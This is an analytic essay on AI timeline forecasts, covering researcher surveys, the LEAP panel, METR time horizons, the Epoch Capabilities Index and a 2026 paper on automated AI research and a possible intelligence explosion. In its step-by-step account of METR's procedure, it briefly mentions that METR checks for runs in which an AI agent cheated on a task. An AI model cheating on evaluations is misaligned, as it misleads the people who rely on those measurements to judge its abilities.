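The respondents' forecasts for narrower tasks were less consistent. From 2022 to 2023, dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers now expected 15 later than they had then. Yet they had brought forward the date for HLMI, when machines would do everything. They would be unlikely to do this if they had worked out that date from their forecasts for individual tasks, so it is probably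 more of an overall impression.

AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. Surveys like this are slow to appear. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its methods still listed the 2024 results as coming soon, so the answers were at least ten months old before anyone outside AI Impacts could read them.

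### Why the same survey gave 2047 and 2116

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 respondents to a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 to one about full automation of labour. The first group's combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second group's was a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

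The respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, which is inconsistent with the definitions of the two terms. An occupation consists of tasks, so if unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. Similar gaps appeared in the 2016 survey (75 years) and the 2022 survey (104 years). Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes them.

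They mention two differences between the questions. One is that respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while respondents to the full automation question did not. Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research might therefore give full automation a later date. But in the fixed-years format, the median answer for a date 20 years away was 30% for HLMI and only 2% for full automation. For expected disruption to explain that gap, the full automation group would have to put the chance that science continues undisturbed at no more than about 7%, assuming the two groups otherwise had the same beliefs.

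The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. People asked about full automation of labour first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore answered with a hard case in mind, while the group asked about HLMI went straight to "every task" and may have pictured most tasks. If so, 2116 is the more careful answer to the question as AI Impacts wrote it, and 2047 is closer to a forecast for AI that can do nearly everything. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

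The wording may also have affected the answers, since "machine intelligence" suggests mental work, while "labour" also suggests physical work such as bricklaying. Respondents to both questions were told to judge feasibility and ignore adoption, but adoption is harder to ignore for an occupation, which comes with licences, unions and customers, than for a task. Hinton also confused feasibility with adoption when he predicted the end of radiology.

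Another survey question gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. But this forecast was for separate areas of research, and AI could match people in each of them while still being unable to do some jobs. The median respondent also gave about even odds to the argument that AI systems doing research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. If they did, it is hard to see why the last few occupations would take most of a century to automate, as the later date implies.

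Most writers quote only the earlier date, so readers rarely see the problem. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He suggested combining the two sets of answers with equal weight. Using medians, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

I would not read much into 2073 either.

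AI Impacts got answers ranging from the 2040s to the next century when it asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways that should have produced the same date. Respondents also disagreed widely with one another, and the middle half put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Researchers clearly came to expect human-level AI sooner between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That comparison is more reliable than any of the dates, because the wording and its faults stayed the same.

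### The LEAP panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments but usually don't specialise in AI.

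Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
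- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

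These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so they don't imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the chance for each date by the 80% chance that the panel does agree gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is more useful than the dates alone, but it is rough because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same person.

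AGI as LEAP defines it is also much easier to achieve than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and it can cost five times as much as a person. AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI by 2047, and they were surveyed two and a half years earlier, before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents. The LEAP experts are therefore considerably more cautious, even though the two dates are similar.

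The institute had not asked about AGI in this way before, so the panel's dates can't show whether opinions are changing. It did repeat a first-round question about how much AI will matter by 2040. The answers use the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

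| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover people who answered both times. Over the nine months, the share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The experts still think AI will probably resemble electricity more than agriculture, but they now put the chance of level 9 or 10 at 35%.

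### How far the answers depend on the group

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached did not answer its survey, and people who already think about superhuman AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias with an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and just 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. It also looked up details of non-respondents and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average. The Asia-educated researchers who did answer expected HLMI sooner, so a complete response might have given a slightly earlier date. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but AI Impacts could look up only background facts about non-respondents, such as where they had studied, and so could not compare their opinions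 with those of respondents.

Who is invited to take a survey makes a bigger difference to the results. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

| Group | Date of survey | Milestone | Median or 50% date |
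|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks | 2047, if before 2100 |

The safety leaders and the LEAP experts answered within three months of each other, so new developments can't account for much of the 17-year gap between their forecasts. The safety leaders' milestone even includes manual jobs, and several said they would have named an earlier year for computer work alone. Half of the safety leaders chose a year from 2031 to 2036, a narrow range on a subject where AI researchers in general disagree by a century.

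The agreement is probably due in large part to how people come to attend such a meeting. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to devote a career to its dangers, and is less likely to be invited. The safety leaders could still be right, as they may have chosen the work because they had studied the question and concluded that AGI was near. But 59 people who know each other and read the same arguments provide much less evidence than 59 independent estimates would.

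AI companies select people in a similar way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers said the same about theirs. Anthropic's employees see new models before other people do, and much of their work is programming, which AI does well. They also chose to join a company whose leaders expect very powerful AI soon, and they stand to gain if it arrives.

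Short estimates also come from people outside the AI field. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. On Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, the median date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Profession seems to matter little within LEAP, and may matter less than which panel a person is on. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in LEAP's first three rounds, only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

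Grace and colleagues also admit that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting ability. Superforecasters have that ability, but they earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and world events that were settled fairly soon. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about AI 25 years ahead. Wording affects superforecasters' answers too. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. When the organisers later asked them about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The second milestone is harder, but perhaps not by enough to explain the gap.

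In the same tournament, the experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. By 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP gave a date three years earlier than the experts'. They may have been correcting an earlier mistake. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. Opinions have also moved since LEAP's spring round closed. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, though they are a small group who have long expected fast progress.

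### The mistake in an early LEAP question

The organisers of even a well-designed panel can misread its results. In its first round, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

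*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares, not the probabilities of the scenarios. For example, one expert might be sure that progress will be moderate to fast, and expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

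The blogger titotal explained the problem in detail and discussed it with the institute, which corrected its report in November 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Panelists will also be choosing only the best match of three scenarios, so even a unanimous vote for rapid progress wouldn't mean that AI had cured cancer. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the main error because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The result still depends on how readily a few hundred people will admit that AI has overtaken 90% of professionals, including some of the panelists themselves.

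## How forecasts are made from trends

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI ability, a growth rate for that measure, and a threshold that will count as human-level work. If the measure doubles every *d* months and has to grow by a factor of *F* to reach the threshold, it will get there in *d* × log₂ *F* months. Other people can check the forecaster's three choices, whereas a survey respondent can name a year without explaining where it came from.

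Most of the disagreement comes from the threshold, the point on the scale that corresponds to human-level work. Past data can't show where that point is, and plausible answers differ by a factor of a thousand or far more. Past models do give evidence about the rate, and forecasters who look at the same data rarely differ on it by much more than a factor of two.

### Comparing computers with the brain

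The earliest forecasts of this kind predicted when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing would be needed to match the retina and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave about 10 trillion operations a second. Extrapolating from the falling price of computing, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that figure by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Kurzweil reached his 2029 forecast in a similar way. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020, and allowed most of another decade for the software.

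Hardware improved faster than Moravec predicted. By 2017, 13 years ahead of his schedule, a $700 graphics card could do more than 10 trillion operations a second. That matched the brain's raw speed, but no desktop computer could do a person's job because nobody knew how to train one to use that speed.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest estimate was the computing a brain does while growing up, 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds). Her highest was all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The estimates in between were for training a neural network of roughly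 the brain's size. She weighted the estimates by plausibility, combined them with forecasts of computing prices, algorithms and spending, and got a median date of about 2050.

The lowest and highest thresholds differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, it takes about 16 years to get from the lowest to the highest. GPT-4 had already passed the lowest in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, but it did not cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she lowered the threshold after concluding that it would be enough for AI to automate AI research.

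### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon, which doesn't require an estimate of what the brain computes. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

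METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a statistical critique by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result as a success or a failure. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and in four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value.
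3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α reflects the agent's overall ability and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by 1.39/β doublings. In May 2026 METR's readings were at least 16 hours at 50%, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the first figure was exactly 16 hours, the two are 2.4 doublings apart and β is about 0.59.

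A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The odds of success are about even across such tasks but vary from one to another. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work, such as freelancers or new hires. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster, so the horizon would be shorter if METR measured it in an experienced employee's hours.

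### How fast the time horizon has grown

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a forecast she made from the trend in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she guessed 24 because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the later reading for Mythos Preview. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest figure, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing the news site The Information.

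| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
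| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (success rate not stated) | Faisal |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Growth has been faster lately, but how much faster depends on the start date. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days, a little over four months, from 2023 on. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues at about three. Faisal reports 3.6 months as of November 2026. The table shows a similar rate, with the horizon doubling three times in the ten months from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

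The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks are included. When METR added long tasks and removed flawed ones for its January update, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period hardly changed.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. With doublings every three months, a factor of 2.3 changes a forecast date by less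 than four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would change the slope. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

### From three hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues used a working month, about 167 hours, as a threshold. Reaching it from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would take growth by a factor of 54, or about 5.75 doublings. Reaching it from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours, a working week, would take only about two doublings. The newer figure is probably for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, so a forecast that starts from it predicts when AI will meet a lower standard of reliability.

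| Doubling time | From 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | From 40 hours, probably at 50%, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 40 months: September 2029 | 14 months: November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 21 months: February 2028 | 7 months: April 2027 |
| 3 months | 17 months: October 2027 | 6 months: March 2027 |
| 3 months, then 10% shorter each time | 14 months: July 2027 | 6 months: March 2027 |

If the 80% horizon kept doubling every three months, it would reach about six working months by June 2028. This fits the extrapolation by Chan and colleagues, who expect AI systems to complete tasks that take several months by mid-2028.

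The last two rows differ by three months at most, although the final row describes an intelligence explosion. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 3/0.1, or 30 months, so the curve goes to infinity in November 2028. On the steady trend, the 80% horizon would be about 19 working months by then. Whether there will be an explosion therefore matters little for forecasting when AI will complete month-long tasks, but it matters for forecasts about 2029.

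A stricter threshold changes the date much more. Suppose human-level work means completing year-long projects with 99% success. Starting from 40 hours at 50% success, a working year is 5.6 doublings away. On METR's curve with β at 0.59, going from 50% to 99% success takes another 7.8. The total of about 13.5 doublings takes 40 months at the three-month rate, which gives January 2030, and nearly eight years at the seven-month rate, which gives mid-2034. At the three-month rate, the stricter threshold moves the date by almost three years, whereas switching to the seven-month rate under the easier threshold moved it by eight months.

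Someone has to choose the success rate used to define a model's horizon, and 50% is low for most jobs. On the same curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about four minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is shaky, since METR says measuring it would require many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

It isn't clear that any task length would work as a threshold. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. Naam (2026) uses company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that horizons are far shorter on real research than on METR's tasks. If the horizon in some field is a hundredth of METR's and grows at the same rate, AI in that field is 6.6 doublings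 behind, or 20 months at the fast rate and almost four years at the slow one.

METR has started to test work that calls for judgement. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed tests of AI, which METR's researchers rated. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The ratings in the first test suggest improvement, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

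### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI covers a wider range of abilities by merging many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like METR's measure, it uses item-response theory, the statistics with which examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The predicted score is

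1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models that share no benchmark can still be on the same scale, provided that other models link them. When the best models reach nearly full marks on one benchmark, harder ones can continue the scale.

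However, Nguyen and Fithian note that an ECI score is harder to interpret than human working time. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers. No score means "as good as a person", so an ECI forecast needs a threshold from somewhere else.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above the earlier trend. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

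At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. Fable 5.2 made that gain about two months after the previous record, so it gained roughly two months on the pace. That lead is small, and even a perfectly steady trend would have some records above the line because developers release models at irregular intervals. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score makes a fluke in testing one model less likely, but the two models came out almost together, so their scores are little help in predicting how fast progress will be from here.

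### Whether the trend has bent

Both measures steepened around 2024. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to three or four, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The agreement is some evidence that the change was not a quirk of METR's tasks, although the two measures cover many of the same models. The date of the change is less certain. Using the data available in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden break.

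The trend may have changed a second time in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities had since advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research, but it is very uncertain how to interpret what it saw. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

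Something other than a feedback loop could have caused the two changes of slope. One possibility is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Developers used it much more heavily from 2024, and it works particularly well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They could scale it up very fast while it used little of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of that budget. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

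Part of the change in 2024 may also come from METR's choice of human time as a scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with task length, and found that it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a tenfold increase. The leading models' horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so they would have grown unusually fast even if ability had improved steadily. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because difficulty rises normally at those longer lengths.

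A feedback loop that leads to an explosion would keep shortening the doubling time. If the doubling time had been four months in January 2024 and each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, it would have fallen by a tenth of a month every month, to about 18 days by November 2026. The reported figure was 3.6 months, so no loop of that strength has been running since 2024. A loop that began in 2026 could still be too recent to show in these data. AI tools could also have given research a one-time speedup.

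METR compared curves in 2025, and an exponential fitted the horizons much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. But those data ended in March 2025, before the possible second change. If forecasters can add a bend wherever growth seems to speed up, they can fit almost any history with a few straight segments without being able to predict when the next bend will come.

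### Where extrapolation breaks down

METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. Only 31 of these take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. The November update includes much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would need for them instead of measuring it. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the trend could appear to bend where the new tasks take over from the old ones.

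The choice of scale matters here, as it does for chess ratings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units as a thermometer does, so the data can't settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". For much the same models, the ECI has risen by a steady number of points a year while the time horizon has grown exponentially. At recent rates, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points. Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about the size of an improvement. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by 2027 can still turn out right or wrong whatever scale the forecaster used, but the forecaster needs a reason to extend a straight line on that scale rather than another.

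Exponential growth can also be the beginning of an S-curve, which levels off. Ord gives the standard equation, which can be written

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

where *A* is the quantity that grows, *k* its initial growth rate and *K* its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential, far too little to notice in METR's data. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, *A* would go from there to half the ceiling in two years, and its growth rate would have halved. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and tiny differences in the early data would produce wildly different ceilings. That is a sensible statistical decision, but it leaves open whether a ceiling is two years away.

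Growth in spending and chips may stop before AI reaches any technical ceiling. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, developers have to nearly triple their spending annually to keep training compute growing fourfold, and the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $190 billion in five years. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at their past rate, effective compute would take more than twice as long to double as it does now. If the time horizon depended only on effective compute, a three-month doubling time would then lengthen to about seven months, the rate that METR first reported. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find and test better algorithms.

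## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

In a paper published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues ask how the trend in AI progress would change once AI does the research. Hinton, one of the paper's 22 authors, mostly gave dates in his interviews, but the paper describes a mechanism, with equations that other people can check.

### The authors and their claim

Hinton's co-authors include two Turing Award winners, Bengio and the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto. Several others work for companies that build AI. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the economist Anton Korinek works at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, adds that Dawn Song of Berkeley is also Meta's vice-president of AI research, and that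 all the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

Like the Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026, these authors have inside knowledge and stand to gain from high expectations of AI. But their paper asks governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their research, and placing outside auditors inside the companies. The authors would be unlikely to propose this oversight if they only wanted to advertise.

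The paper argues that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, meaning one that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but says the stakes are high enough to prepare anyway. It says AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, but also writes that, according to them, self-improving AI "will create" one, while the paper says only that it could.

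### One trip round the loop

The feedback loop runs like this:

1. A company trains an AI system that can do some or all of the work of an AI researcher.
2. It runs many copies of the system on the chips it already owns.
3. The copies find better algorithms, training data and code.
4. The company uses these to build a successor that does the same research with less computing power, or does research that the old system couldn't do.
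5. The successor takes over at step 2, where the same chips now supply more research labour than before.

The authors focus on software because a company can start using a better model almost immediately. Better chips would also strengthen the feedback loop, but they first require factories and data centres that take years to build.

Earlier technologies had similar feedback loops, such as engineers using computers to design faster computers, but no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues think the difference depends on how much of the work the technology takes over. If design tools made half of an engineer's job instantaneous, the job would still take half as long as before, however good the tools became. As AI takes over more of the research, less human work remains to limit the speedup, and at full automation none remains.

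The authors argue that extra labour matters because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That is plausible, but it supports their claim less than it seems to, because losing researchers could hurt progress much more than gaining them would help. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would drop its less promising projects first, while one that suddenly had ten times as many researchers would have to find useful work for the new ones.

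### Twenty million researchers

How much labour would the chips supply? Chan and colleagues work this out in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

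10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it had to think a hundred times longer to do expert work, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, which is still far more people than any AI company employs. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for its customers. A more serious problem is that twenty million researchers would be less than twenty million times as useful as one, because they would all need worthwhile work to do and chips to test their ideas.

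The automated workforce would also grow without any new chips. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If software accounted for the whole decline, the same chips could run a hundred times as many automated researchers after about two years at the slower rate, or eight months at the faster one. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the decline, so the real times would be longer. By comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

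### The condition for acceleration

Against this growing workforce stands the fact that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for the contest between the two, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software. If today's algorithms need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, *A* has tripled. *E* is the amount of research labour. The left side is the speed at which software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to read:

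growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the growth rate rises with more labour. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and a second million researchers add less than the first million. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If β is 1 and the labour stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles.

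With human researchers, *E* depends on how many people the companies hire. Under full automation it depends on the software, and the authors set *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this gives

growth rate = *k*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

So when software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows.

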